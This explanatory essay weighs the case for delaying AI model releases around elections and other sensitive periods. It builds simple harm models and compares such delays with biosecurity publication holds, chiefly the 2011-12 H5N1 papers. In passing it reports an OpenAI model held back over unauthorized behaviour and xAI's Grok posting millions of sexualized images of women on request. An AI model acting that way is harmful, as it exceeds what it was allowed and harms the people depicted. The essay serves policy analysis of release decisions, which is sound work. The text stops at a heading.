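# Delaying AI Releases Around Elections and Other Sensitive Periods: Lessons from Biosecurity Moratoria

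## What does it mean to time an AI release around a sensitive period?

In February 2024, OpenAI previewed Sora, a tool that generates realistic videos from written descriptions. When the Wall Street Journal asked Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, about releasing it before the US election that November, she said the company would not release anything it lacked confidence in "when it comes to how it might affect global elections" (Hetzner, 2024, *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern*). OpenAI released Sora to paying subscribers on 9 December, five weeks after the vote.

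Timing a release around a sensitive period means choosing when outsiders get a new AI tool based partly on what else is happening in the world. Companies constantly time launches for commercial reasons. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said that Sora still cost too much to run, for example. The safety argument is that the same tool can do more damage in some weeks than in others. Biologists have argued for decades about whether to hold back research that could help someone cause an epidemic, and people who write about AI releases often borrow from that debate. People in both debates use some words loosely, especially "release", "delay" and "moratorium".

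### What counts as a release, and which releases a developer can undo

A release makes a model or feature available to people outside the developer, so use by the developer's own staff does not count. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and generating data while the company had no plan to offer it to anyone else. Internal use carries its own risks, but it does not give fraudsters or propagandists access to the model.

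Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranges release options in six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Most releases take one of three forms. In a hosted product, people type into a website or an app, and the model runs on the company's computers. With a programming interface (an API), other people's software sends requests to the model, which still runs on the company's computers, so the company can see who is requesting what and limit the rate of requests. With an open-weight model, anyone can download and run the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves.

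A developer can withdraw a model it offers through a hosted product or an interface. OpenAI withdrew Sora, and the launch announcement, *Sora is here* (2024), now carries a notice that the product is unavailable as of 26 April 2026. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists what a developer who keeps the weights can still do after launch: update the safety filters, monitor how people use the model, revoke access, or shut the system down. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of these options. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts that as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated person can find a copy that someone else has stored. Developers can also release fixes, but nobody has to install them. The remaining measures mostly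 help trace models. Developers can watermark weights or work out which original a modified model descends from, though the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges that a misuser can defeat both with some effort.

Switching off a service does not remove what people have already made with it, and a fake video from a product's first week can keep circulating long after the product is gone. A model kept on a company's own servers can also leak. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked after 12 days.

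### Releasing in steps

In a staged release, a developer releases an AI system in steps, each reaching more users or offering more capability, and can stop between steps. The standard example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest. Between releases, OpenAI studied possible harms with outside partners.

Each step can also give the same model to more people. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a developer who starts by giving access to a few chosen businesses, keeps every copy on its own servers so that it can fix or shut down all of them at once, and then widens access. The developer publishes the weights last, if at all.

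Restricted access is a stage in which only selected people may use the model. ABC News' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* reports that before Sora's launch, OpenAI said it wanted to engage with artists, policymakers and others first. At launch, it still limited one feature, involving the likeness of real people, to a small group of testers. Restricted access works much better with a hosted model than with a downloadable one, because a company can cancel an account, whereas an approved user who has the weights can pass them on.

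In all of these cases, the developer decides who gets access and when. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that regulators run the access tiers instead.

### Sensitive periods

A sensitive period, such as an election, is a time when the same misuse would do more harm than usual. *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* (Harper, 2024), written for the Center for Democracy and Technology, gives the example of a fake video in which a candidate concedes or dies. If voters see it on or near election day, some may stay at home. If the same video appeared a year earlier, journalists would have months to expose it and there would be no election for voters to skip.

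The closest thing to an official answer on how long a sensitive period around an election lasts comes from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024), which recommend that election safeguards be in place at least one to six months before an electoral period and continue for at least a month after the vote. The Commission asked large platforms and search engines for dedicated teams and other precautions, but did not ask anyone to stop launching products. Its timeline still suggests that a sensitive period lasts at least two months and can easily last more than half a year.

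That is awkward for a company with customers in many countries. Harper counts more than 80 countries with elections in 2024. A developer that observed even the short version of the Commission's window around each of them would have had few or no free weeks that year. So a developer has to choose which elections to observe or hold the product back country by country. It can hold back a hosted product this way, as OpenAI did when it launched Sora without the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, but not a file that anyone can download.

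An epidemic, a war, or the days between finding a software flaw and fixing it can also be sensitive periods. A developer cannot look up in advance when these will end.

Adoption lag also complicates the choice of when the period should start. After a release, people need time to hear about the tool, learn it and build something around it before they can misuse it at scale. If that takes two months, a launch on the eve of a vote may threaten that vote less than a launch the summer before.

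### Waiting for a date and waiting for a condition

A calendar-based delay ends on a set date, as when a company finishes a voice-cloning tool in September but releases it the day after a November election. Pure examples are rare, but Midjourney, an image generator, did something similar with a product already on the market. According to PBS's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump* (2024), the company began blocking fake images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in March 2024, and its chief executive, David Holz, called the block temporary and tied it to the election.

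A condition-based delay ends when some work is finished, such as a patch, a safeguard or a review. In September 2026 OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar", not because of an election or other scheduled event. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior, according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

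A company that delays a release until after an election assumes that the danger comes from the timing. Its tool is no safer in November than it was in September, but there is no longer a vote to disrupt. A company that waits for a safeguard assumes that the danger comes from the tool itself, or from everyone's weak defenses, and that somebody will use the time to reduce it. If nobody does, the delay achieves nothing. A fixed date is easier to verify, though, because anyone can check whether it has passed, while the developer usually decides whether a model has met the required standard.

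Real delays often combine a date with a condition. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced it would hold back its newest model for six weeks to improve its protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, added that the company could wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. The date in that plan is for a review, and release depends on whether the company is satisfied. Murati's remark about Sora also states a condition (confidence), although the launch that followed looks from outside like waiting for a date.

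Some advice involves no waiting of either kind. Harper asked developers never to release tools that clone real people's voices, and to enforce their election rules all year.

### Dual-use and gain-of-function research

Dual-use research has results that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the record of a National Academies workshop on how to share computer-based biology safely, includes an example from chemistry of how close the two can be. Sean Ekins runs a company that uses AI to look for medicines. For a conference talk, he and his colleagues used their model to look for poisons instead, and it designed molecules with properties like those of VX, a chemical weapon. People later contacted Ekins hoping to use the technology for that purpose, and he refused.

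Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is uncontroversial, such as giving a bacterium the gene to make human insulin. The American Society for Microbiology says the technique has helped vaccine and cancer research and calls the experiments that raise safety concerns "an extremely small subset" of the field, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research*.

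The dispute is over that subset, the experiments that may make a pathogen (a virus or microbe that causes disease) spread more easily or cause worse illness. US officials now call these "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The term became famous in the early 2010s, when researchers identified mutations that could let bird flu pass through the air between mammals. Researchers do such work for defense, so they know which mutations to watch for in nature. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told the National Academies workshop that scientists know too little about the bird flu now circulating in cows, partly because research on it has been so hard to do.

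An experiment of this kind carries two separate dangers. The altered virus might escape from the laboratory, or someone might use the published paper as a recipe. Withholding the paper does not reduce the risk of an escape.

### Three things called a moratorium

People use the word "moratorium" for three different acts in biology.

A publication hold keeps finished results, or part of them, out of print for a time. Authors and editors usually make the decision. When the journal *Science* received work on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would, the editor, Barbara Jasny, had no policy to follow. She consulted a range of experts, including federal law enforcement, and then limited what the journal printed. By then the experiments were long over, and the researchers knew their full results.

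Researchers can also agree to stop experimenting. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, and the next year a conference at Asilomar in California worked out the terms for resuming them. Unlike a publication hold, such an agreement restricts the laboratory work itself, but it binds only those who choose to keep it. The two are easy to confuse. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites Asilomar as a precedent for restricting the dissemination of science, although the biologists suspended laboratory work.

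The remaining act is a funding pause, in which a government suspends money for a class of research. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), Executive Order 14292 told US agencies in May 2025 to end support for certain gain-of-function research by foreign entities and to suspend other federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new framework was ready. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, then suspended its own support "at least until implementation" of the new policy, according to a notice reproduced on the University of Maine's *Research Compliance* page. This pause was condition-based, but funding did not resume when the condition was met in July 2026, because the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research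 outright.

A funding pause stops only the work that depends on that funding. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) points out that many past US rules on risky biology applied to government grantees and relied on voluntary commitments for much of the private sector.

Delaying the release of a finished AI model is most like a publication hold, because the developer already has the result while everyone else waits. Pausing the training of a model is more like stopping experiments. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and about a week later held back Astra. The funding pause has no close counterpart among AI companies that rely on private money. The US funding pauses are therefore a loose precedent for delaying an AI release, since they act at an earlier stage and work by withholding money.

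### Why people compare the two fields

Comparisons between AI release decisions and biosecurity date back at least to GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI initially withheld the full model for fear of misuse, and some prominent researchers called the decision futile or a publicity stunt. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, responded that biology and computer security had already faced such decisions and developed procedures for them. Drawing on those fields, they divided the question of how to release research into what to release, when, and to whom, which allows many options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) also draws on biosecurity, from its access controls to its publication norms.

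The first similarity between releasing an AI model and publishing a paper is that both are hard to undo. Steinn Sigurðsson, who represented a large online archive of scientific papers at the National Academies workshop, said that once something is on the internet "the content is forever", and that taking a paper down can draw attention to it. Downloaded model weights are similarly hard to recall. A developer can switch off a hosted product, so the comparison fits open-weight models best.

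The other similarity is that someone else may do the work anyway. A substitute is another available tool that lets a misuser do much the same thing, and the more substitutes there are, the less any one developer's restraint helps. Whittlestone and Ovadya report that people often doubt restricted release on the grounds that, if enough people want a technology, another group will probably build and publish it. The same objection comes up in biology. Gronvall told the workshop that dangerous work which stops in the United States can continue elsewhere. Lynda Stuart, another speaker, doubted that withholding data from a published biological model would stop a determined misuser, who could retrain it on different data.

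Sigurðsson concluded that restrictions are usually futile because they tend only to delay the spread of information. That is a serious objection to trying to keep a recipe secret for good, but it has less force against a developer who wants to get past an election and needs a delay of only a few months. Whittlestone and Ovadya make a related point from computer security, where people who find a flaw commonly keep it secret just long enough for someone to build the defense.

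## When does waiting reduce harm?

Suppose a company finishes a voice-cloning tool and holds it back for the eight weeks around an election. The delay can reduce harm in three ways. Fraudsters and propagandists lack the tool when they could do the most damage with it. They also have it for eight fewer weeks overall. And everyone else gets eight weeks to prepare. Phone companies could use that time to make caller IDs harder to fake, and election officials could set up a way for voters to check suspicious messages.

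An eight-week delay shortens misusers' access by the same amount in March as in October, and phone companies get just as much done during it. Only missing the pre-election peak depends on the date, so the case for waiting until after an election has to rest on that.

Delaying a release gives people less time to misuse the tool, but that alone is a weak reason to wait, because people also lose the tool's benefits during the delay. If the tool does more harm than good in an ordinary week, the company shouldn't release it after the election either, and if it does more good than harm, each ordinary week of waiting is a net loss. A temporary delay makes sense only when a period of unusually high risk will end or a defense will become available.

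### From release to misuse

*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) traces how a capability such as voice cloning comes into regular criminal use. Would-be misusers first have to learn that it exists and believe it would help them. Then they have to get it working, which is much easier if it fits something they already do. A gang that runs phone scams, for example, can add a cloned voice without changing much else. Finally, they have to find it worthwhile, or they will drop it.

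This process is hard to reverse because a tool is difficult to take away from misusers once it is easy to use and they know it is worth using. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the "access ratchet", after the mechanism that turns in only one direction. A delay cannot reverse this, but they cautiously suggest in a footnote that it could slow the process, perhaps for long enough to strengthen society's defenses. They do not estimate how much time a delay would provide.

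They also describe a "disinformation ratchet", in which people win power through disinformation, then use that power to spread more of it and to weaken efforts to stop them. If that happens, the harm continues after the election, and counting only the fake videos from the final weeks would understate the peak in harm.

The adoption lag, from release to misuse at scale, varies widely and can be as short as a few days. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, where users could ask it to alter photographs. On 31 December 2025, Musk posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Until then, Grok had been posting about 35,000 images a day. Over the next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million, or nearly half a million a day, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.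 They estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualized images of women. Users needed no skill or new software, and Musk's post had publicized the feature.

Misuse of Stable Diffusion took longer to develop. Stability AI published the image generator's weights in August 2022, and the sexual images people first made with it were mostly of celebrities. A technique called DreamBooth, released that September, let users adapt the model to depict any person from three to five photographs, and volunteers then built simpler interfaces. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that communities devoted to making such images without consent formed within months. Misuse of generative AI was still growing steeply two years later. A US center that collects reports of child sexual exploitation received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024.

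Propagandists also take time to adopt new models. DC Weekly, a fake American news site run by a Russian influence operation, copied articles from other outlets until 20 September 2023, when it began rewriting them with OpenAI's GPT-3. This was almost ten months after ChatGPT had made language models famous. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative propaganda* that the site's daily output then rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, although they could not rule out other changes at the site. The operators already had a website, sources to copy and a staff of invented journalists, so they could use the model at full scale as soon as they adopted it.

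The lag between a release and its misuse can vary with the kind of misuse. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a dark-web forum, for mentions of generative AI. In the hacking community, mentions rose from about one every four months before ChatGPT's release to 19 a month after it. The community that discusses attacks on banks first mentioned AI 18 months after the release, and the money-laundering community first did so after 27 months. These figures are rough, because the last two communities had only eight mentions between them and criminals do not post everything they do. But they suggest that people can take up a tool for one part of a crime long before they use it for another.

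### Putting numbers on a delay

Let h(t) be the harm in week t if people are misusing the tool at full scale, and let L be the adoption lag in weeks. An eight-week delay then prevents eight weeks of misuse, starting L weeks after the original release date. Let A be the total harm in those weeks.

Let p be the share of later harm that defenses built during the wait will prevent, and R the harm that would otherwise follow the delayed release. The harm avoided is then A + pR. Some of it would happen anyway, because misusers can turn to substitutes. If s is the share of misuse that substitutes would allow, and B is the value of the benefits lost by waiting, the delay pays if:

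(1 − s) × (A + pR) > B

This example uses invented numbers. It covers a fixed period of 52 weeks that begins with an eight-week election window. Full-scale misuse does 5 units of harm a week during the window and 1 unit a week afterwards. For now, we assume there is no adoption lag, no substitute and no new defense.

If the company releases the tool as the election window opens, the harm over the year is 8 × 5 + 44 × 1 = 84. If it waits until the window closes, the harm is 44. Waiting avoids 40, but any eight-week delay would avoid 8 of that by shortening access, so the election accounts for 32. The 8 is avoided only if access ends on a fixed date. If the company instead retires every tool a year after launch, a delay moves the year of access without shortening it, and waiting avoids only 32.

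Now suppose the tool's benefits are worth 2 units a week, so an eight-week delay loses 16. Waiting is worthwhile if it avoids 40 units of harm. But if misusers could do 75 percent of the same things with other tools, the delay avoids only 10, and the company should not wait. The harm avoided equals the benefits lost when that share is 60 percent.

The value of s depends on the actor. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes well-resourced adversaries, who can steal a model, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign one, from opportunists, who use whatever is easy to reach. s may be close to 0 for opportunists and close to 1 for a state propaganda team, in which case a delay would hardly matter to that team.

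The chance that an adversary has a substitute for the delayed model rises during the wait, as other tools appear. In Commey's equations, an adversary who starts without a substitute has a 1 − e^(−λt) chance of finding one within t years, where λ is the rate at which such adversaries find them. At the illustrative rate of 0.95 a year that Commey uses for well-resourced adversaries, the chance is about 14 percent after eight weeks and 61 percent after a year. A delay that lasts only until an election is over therefore loses much less of its benefit to new substitutes than a long delay does, although it does nothing about substitutes that already exist.

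### An adoption lag moves the dangerous dates

Now suppose that misusers need 12 weeks to get going. If the company releases the tool when the election window opens, full-scale misuse starts four weeks after the window closes. The release adds no harm during the window, and waiting another eight weeks prevents only the usual 8 units of harm.

The dangerous release dates are earlier. If a tool is released 12 weeks before the window, its misuse reaches full level just as the window opens. To miss the window entirely, the company must delay the release by eight weeks, to four weeks before the window opens.

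| Release date | Adoption lag | Harm inside the window | Harm after the window | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window opens | none | 40 | 44 | 84 |
| Window closes | none | 0 | 44 | 44 |
| 12 weeks before window | 12 weeks | 40 | 44 | 84 |
| 4 weeks before window | 12 weeks | 0 | 44 | 44 |
| Window opens | 12 weeks | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Window closes | 12 weeks | 0 | 32 | 32 |

A partial delay can achieve very little. If the tool is ready 20 weeks before the window, the company has to wait 16 weeks. If it releases the tool after only eight, it prevents eight weeks of misuse at an ordinary time but none during the election. Misuse actually builds up gradually, so the cutoff is less sharp than in the table, but the first weeks of the wait are still the least useful.

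This all depends on knowing the lag, which a company can easily misjudge. Suppose it assumes a lag of 12 weeks and releases the tool four weeks before the window, but the real lag is close to zero, as it was with Grok. People can then misuse the tool throughout the election. Waiting until the window closed would have prevented 44 units of harm and lost 24 units of benefit, so the mistake causes a net loss of 20 units.

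The opposite mistake does less damage here. If the real lag is 12 weeks but the company assumes there is none and waits for the window to close, it gives up 24 in benefits to avoid 12 in harm, a net loss of 12. A company unsure of the lag should therefore lean toward assuming a short one, but only slightly, because if the benefits were worth 2.5 a week instead of 2, the cautious mistake would be the worse one.

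### Time helps only if someone uses it

New defenses, which the example has so far left out, can make a delay worthwhile even when substitutes would otherwise defeat it. Suppose that during the eight weeks phone companies find a way to block faked phone numbers, and that this prevents a quarter of the later harm, or 11 of the remaining 44 units. The block works against every voice-cloning tool, including the substitutes, so the full 11 counts. Together with the 10 from missing the window, that makes 21, which is more than the 16 lost. With s at 75 percent, the formula gives only (1 − 0.75) × (40 + 11), or about 13, because it discounts the new defense as if substitutes could get around it.

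The 11 units count only if the phone companies would not have done the work without the delay. If they would finish on the same date either way, waiting reduces harm only in the weeks before they finish.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses "adaptation buffer" for the period when people know what misusers will soon be able to do with AI but misusers cannot do it yet. Toner argues that this period always ends because the cost of reproducing a given capability falls so fast. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner supports modest delays to lengthen the buffer, provided people use the time, for instance to help power grid operators rework their security, but admits that the buffer may still be too short. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* sorts the work people could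 do in that time into avoiding harmful use, defending against the initial harm and remedying the damage that follows.

Holding a model back from everyone may give defenders no advantage. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a race between defenders and attackers over software flaws. The defender has to find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. Each uncertain step has a fixed chance of success every week, and better AI raises that chance. A step with a one-in-four chance takes four weeks on average.

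Landolt and colleagues had a language model, playing a panel of five security experts, estimate these chances for successive AI models. If both sides have Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the estimates imply that the attacker needs about seven weeks to build an exploit and the defender needs about ten to ship a patch. If the defender has Mythos Preview but the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker needs about 12 weeks and the defender usually finishes first. An embargo doesn't create this advantage, because it leaves both sides with the older model and the attacker still ahead. Restricting access to the new model while admitting defenders early does help.

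After subtracting a penalty for each week of withholding, they found that the best head start was 12 weeks when the two sides were racing over one flaw and 24 weeks when they were racing over two. The longer head start reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth. These lengths are not a recommendation for a real launch, because they depend on the size of the penalty, which had to be assumed for lack of public data. They also don't depend on the date of release, because an unpatched flaw was treated as equally damaging in every week of the race, with no election or other peak.

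Commey's equations give the chance that defenders finish in time, meaning before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders put protection in place at a rate μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the chance is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's illustrative rates, defenders need about five months on average and well-resourced adversaries need a little over a year. An eight-week head start then succeeds only about 30 percent of the time, so a company could not count on having defenses ready by the day after the vote. If defenders instead need two years on average and adversaries need three months, a one-year head start succeeds 11 percent of the time. Extending it indefinitely would barely help, because the adversaries would already have their substitute and further waiting would mostly keep the release from defenders.

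### When the case for waiting fails

An election delay also fails if the risk is the same all year. If misuse does 1 unit of harm every week, the eight-week delay avoids 8 units of harm but loses 16 units of benefit. With benefits of 2 units a week and no substitutes, harm during the delay period would have to be more than twice the ordinary level for waiting to do more good than harm. If substitutes allow 75 percent of the misuse to continue, it would have to be more than eight times that level. The example assumes a fivefold peak, and a developer who wants to rely on such a peak needs evidence for it.

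The benefits of a release can outweigh its harm even when that harm peaks. A delay withholds these benefits, for example from people who would use a voice-cloning tool to translate speech or edit audio. If the benefits were worth 5 units a week, they would equal the harm in the worst weeks, and waiting would gain nothing even if no substitutes were available.

Commey tested how much such assumptions matter by comparing four release policies under 2,048 combinations of them. Keeping a model under controlled access permanently was the best policy in 31.5 percent of the combinations when the benefits of wider release were in the lowest quarter of their range, and in 6.5 percent when they were in the highest. The share varied less with how quickly adversaries found substitutes, falling from 25.3 percent in the slowest quarter to 12.9 percent in the fastest. These percentages depend on the ranges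 Commey chose and do not show how often each policy would be right in practice. They do suggest that debates about delaying a release should examine the lost benefits as carefully as the availability of substitutes.

The developer's own losses are a poor measure of B. Landolt and colleagues point out that a company loses revenue during a delay, so it may wait for less time than would be best for the public. Commey describes the opposite incentive, in which a company that sells access to a hosted model can make money by not publishing the weights, and may call that caution. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that restricting access can concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy organizations and countries, a harm that no company's accounts include.

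### When a delay is worse than none

A delay can leave people worse off than an immediate release if the company then rushes the launch. For example, a company might promise to launch a tool the day after the vote, spend the eight-week delay on other work, and then open the tool to everyone at once to make up for lost time. Without the delay, it might have started with a few hundred users and caught the worst problems early.

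In the example without an adoption lag, 44 units of harm remain after the delay. If a rushed launch doubles the weekly harm, the remaining harm rises to 88 units, more than the 84 from releasing the tool on the first day of the election window. If we also count the 16 units of lost benefits, an increase in weekly harm of about 55 percent cancels the gain from waiting.

When people start using a product soon after its release, the company has little time to fix a bad launch. The number of images Grok made fell sharply after X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January, but the surge had already lasted nine days.

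Announcing a delay can help misusers prepare. Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term "attention hazard" for information that alerts misusers to something they had not thought of. A company that says it is withholding a tool because of an election tells them that the tool works and roughly when to expect it. Suppose a company delays a tool's release from 12 weeks before the window to four weeks before, on the assumption that misusers will need 12 weeks to get going. If the publicity cuts that time to four weeks, full-scale misuse begins on the day the window opens, as it would have without the delay. The harm is again 84, and users have lost eight weeks of the tool's benefits.

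If the company kept quiet about its reasons, phone companies and election officials would not know they had anything to prepare for. Ovadya and Whittlestone acknowledge this conflict and say that some public concern may be necessary before anyone builds the defenses.

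## What happened when biologists held back publications?

Biologists have several times delayed publishing finished work or published it with parts left out. The best-documented case involved two papers on bird flu that reached journals in the autumn of 2011. The US government asked the authors and editors to leave out the methods, and leading flu researchers stopped some of their experiments. Both papers had been published with their methods by the following June.

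The virus, H5N1, rarely infects people, but by early 2012 it had killed about 59 percent of those known to have caught it. The true rate may be lower, since doctors can miss mild cases. The 1918 flu pandemic killed at least 50 million people with a fatality rate of only about 2.5 percent, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018). H5N1 had caused no pandemic because it did not spread easily from person to person, and nobody knew whether it ever could.

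Two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found signs that H5N1 flu might adapt to mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, in which flu resembles human flu in some respects. Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and then submitted a paper to *Science*. Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. The news that H5N1 could adapt to mammals was therefore public before anyone proposed withholding anything, and only the particular mutations and how the teams had arrived at them could still be protected.

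### The advice to leave out the methods

The government referred both manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts on research that people could misuse. On 20 December 2011, NIH announced that the board had advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding, but both journals delayed publication. *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (National Academies, 2013) includes NIH's statement with the dispute's other official documents.

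Health officials who watch for dangerous strains and laboratories that develop vaccines would want the same details that the board wanted to keep unpublished. The plan therefore included giving them secure access, and the government said it was working on a way to do this. If the government failed, leaving out the details would keep them from defenders as well as attackers.

Twenty-two board members explained their unanimous recommendation in *Science* on 31 January 2012, calling it unprecedented in the life sciences. They thought most of the benefit came from warning governments that H5N1 could adapt to mammals. Governments could start preparing without the detailed methods, which might help a person, organization or government build a similar virus.

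According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board also worried, though less at first, that other laboratories might repeat the experiments and have an accident. Leaving out the methods might limit how many laboratories could try.

### Sixty days to talk

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and on experiments with live viruses already known to spread between ferrets. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* quotes them as wanting time "to find the best solutions for opportunities and challenges" arising from the work. NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said they would observe the pause too.

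The pause kept laboratories from making more such viruses, but it did not affect two manuscripts already written. It was also set to end on 20 March, and nobody had said when or on what terms the journals could print the methods.

### Why nobody could make redaction work

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security, then tried to work out how redaction would operate in practice. Someone would have to decide who could see the missing parts, and some organization would have to manage access, send the material securely to laboratories in many countries, and keep it confidential afterwards. The group saw no realistic way to set this up in the short term, partly because the laws of so many countries would apply.

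Some participants also doubted that redaction would hide much. Both teams had used well-known techniques, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing.

The group agreed that redacting these two papers was not viable, given how urgently health agencies needed the information, and that full disclosure was preferable. Before publication, it wanted a plan for explaining the studies to the public and a review of the safety and security questions they raised. It also wanted the pause on experiments to continue until the authorities had settled the conditions for safe work, so the pause no longer had an end date.

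This opinion carried weight but was not independent, because the participants included people directly involved in the research, its oversight or its possible publication. The practical objections are more persuasive than the consensus, since the US government had been looking for a sharing mechanism since December and had not found one either.

### The board reverses itself

On 29 March the US government issued a new policy requiring regular review of the research it funded or conducted on certain dangerous pathogens. The board began a two-day meeting the same day. It had revised manuscripts from both authors, unpublished data on the virus in the field, and a classified security briefing. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

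NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the arguments on both sides of the Fouchier vote. The two sides disagreed mainly about what the paper showed. In January the board members had written that one of the altered viruses remained highly pathogenic, meaning able to cause severe disease. In March the majority concluded from the revised manuscripts that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority concluded from Fouchier's manuscript that his virus appeared to be both. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because he had worked with less virulent strains.

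The two groups also disagreed about whether health agencies would benefit. The majority thought that agencies could use the mutations to judge which strains in birds and other animals were becoming more dangerous, and to decide what vaccines to stockpile. The minority replied that a virus in nature might evolve differently, so watching for the laboratory's mutations could distract from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance was too weak to catch a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread.

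The majority also had a diplomatic reason. Flu surveillance depends on countries where the virus circulates sending samples abroad, and WHO members had agreed only in May 2011 on terms for sharing the samples and the resulting benefits. The majority feared that other countries might cooperate less if the United States was seen as withholding useful results.

The argument continued after the vote. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, wrote to an NIH official on 12 April, and MDedge's *Controversy Over H5N1 Flu Continues* says the apparent consensus collapsed "like a house of cards" once the letter became public. Francis Collins, the NIH director, announced on 20 April that he and the health secretary accepted the board's advice anyway. According to the National Academies timeline, *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

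### The Dutch export license

Dutch officials also held that sending Fouchier's manuscript to a journal in the United States was an export of sensitive technology, which required a license under European rules on dual-use goods. Fouchier argued that the rules exempt basic scientific research, but he applied for a license, and the government granted it in late April 2012. He and the government continued to dispute in court whether he had needed one.

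Collins had acknowledged on 20 April that the Dutch were conducting their own review and that their laws applied to Fouchier's work. The American board could only advise, but the Dutch government claimed a legal power to stop the paper from leaving the country. Such export rules suit goods better than ideas, and Lewis and colleagues note that critics consider them inappropriate for biological research, which usually builds on public information.

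### What ended the hold

Officials attributed the reversal to what they had learned since December. Collins wrote that the revised papers were directly useful for surveillance and did not appear to enable direct misuse. Outsiders could not fully check this because the board had relied partly on unpublished data and secret briefings. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* reported at the time that the board had cited new evidence about surveillance without elaborating.

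Ken Berns, another board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that redaction could not work because there was no good international way to get the details to people who needed them, and "no agency was willing to take it on". In December the board had compared full publication with a plan under which health agencies would still receive the details. By March the realistic alternative to full publication was to keep the details from nearly everyone. A member could therefore change sides without thinking that the papers had become any safer.

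The new oversight policy probably mattered less, because it covers ongoing research and could not make a finished manuscript less useful to an attacker. The board did say the policy had informed its discussion, and some members may have been more willing to let these two papers be published if they expected reviewers to catch the next ones earlier.

Kawaoka's paper came out about four and a half months after NIH announced the board's advice, and Fouchier's about six months after. The hold delayed the papers by less than that, since journals normally take months to review and revise a paper. In that time the authors clarified their results and the government finished its oversight policy, but nobody built the secure channel that the original plan needed, and the details were eventually published for everyone.

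### The pause outlasts the papers

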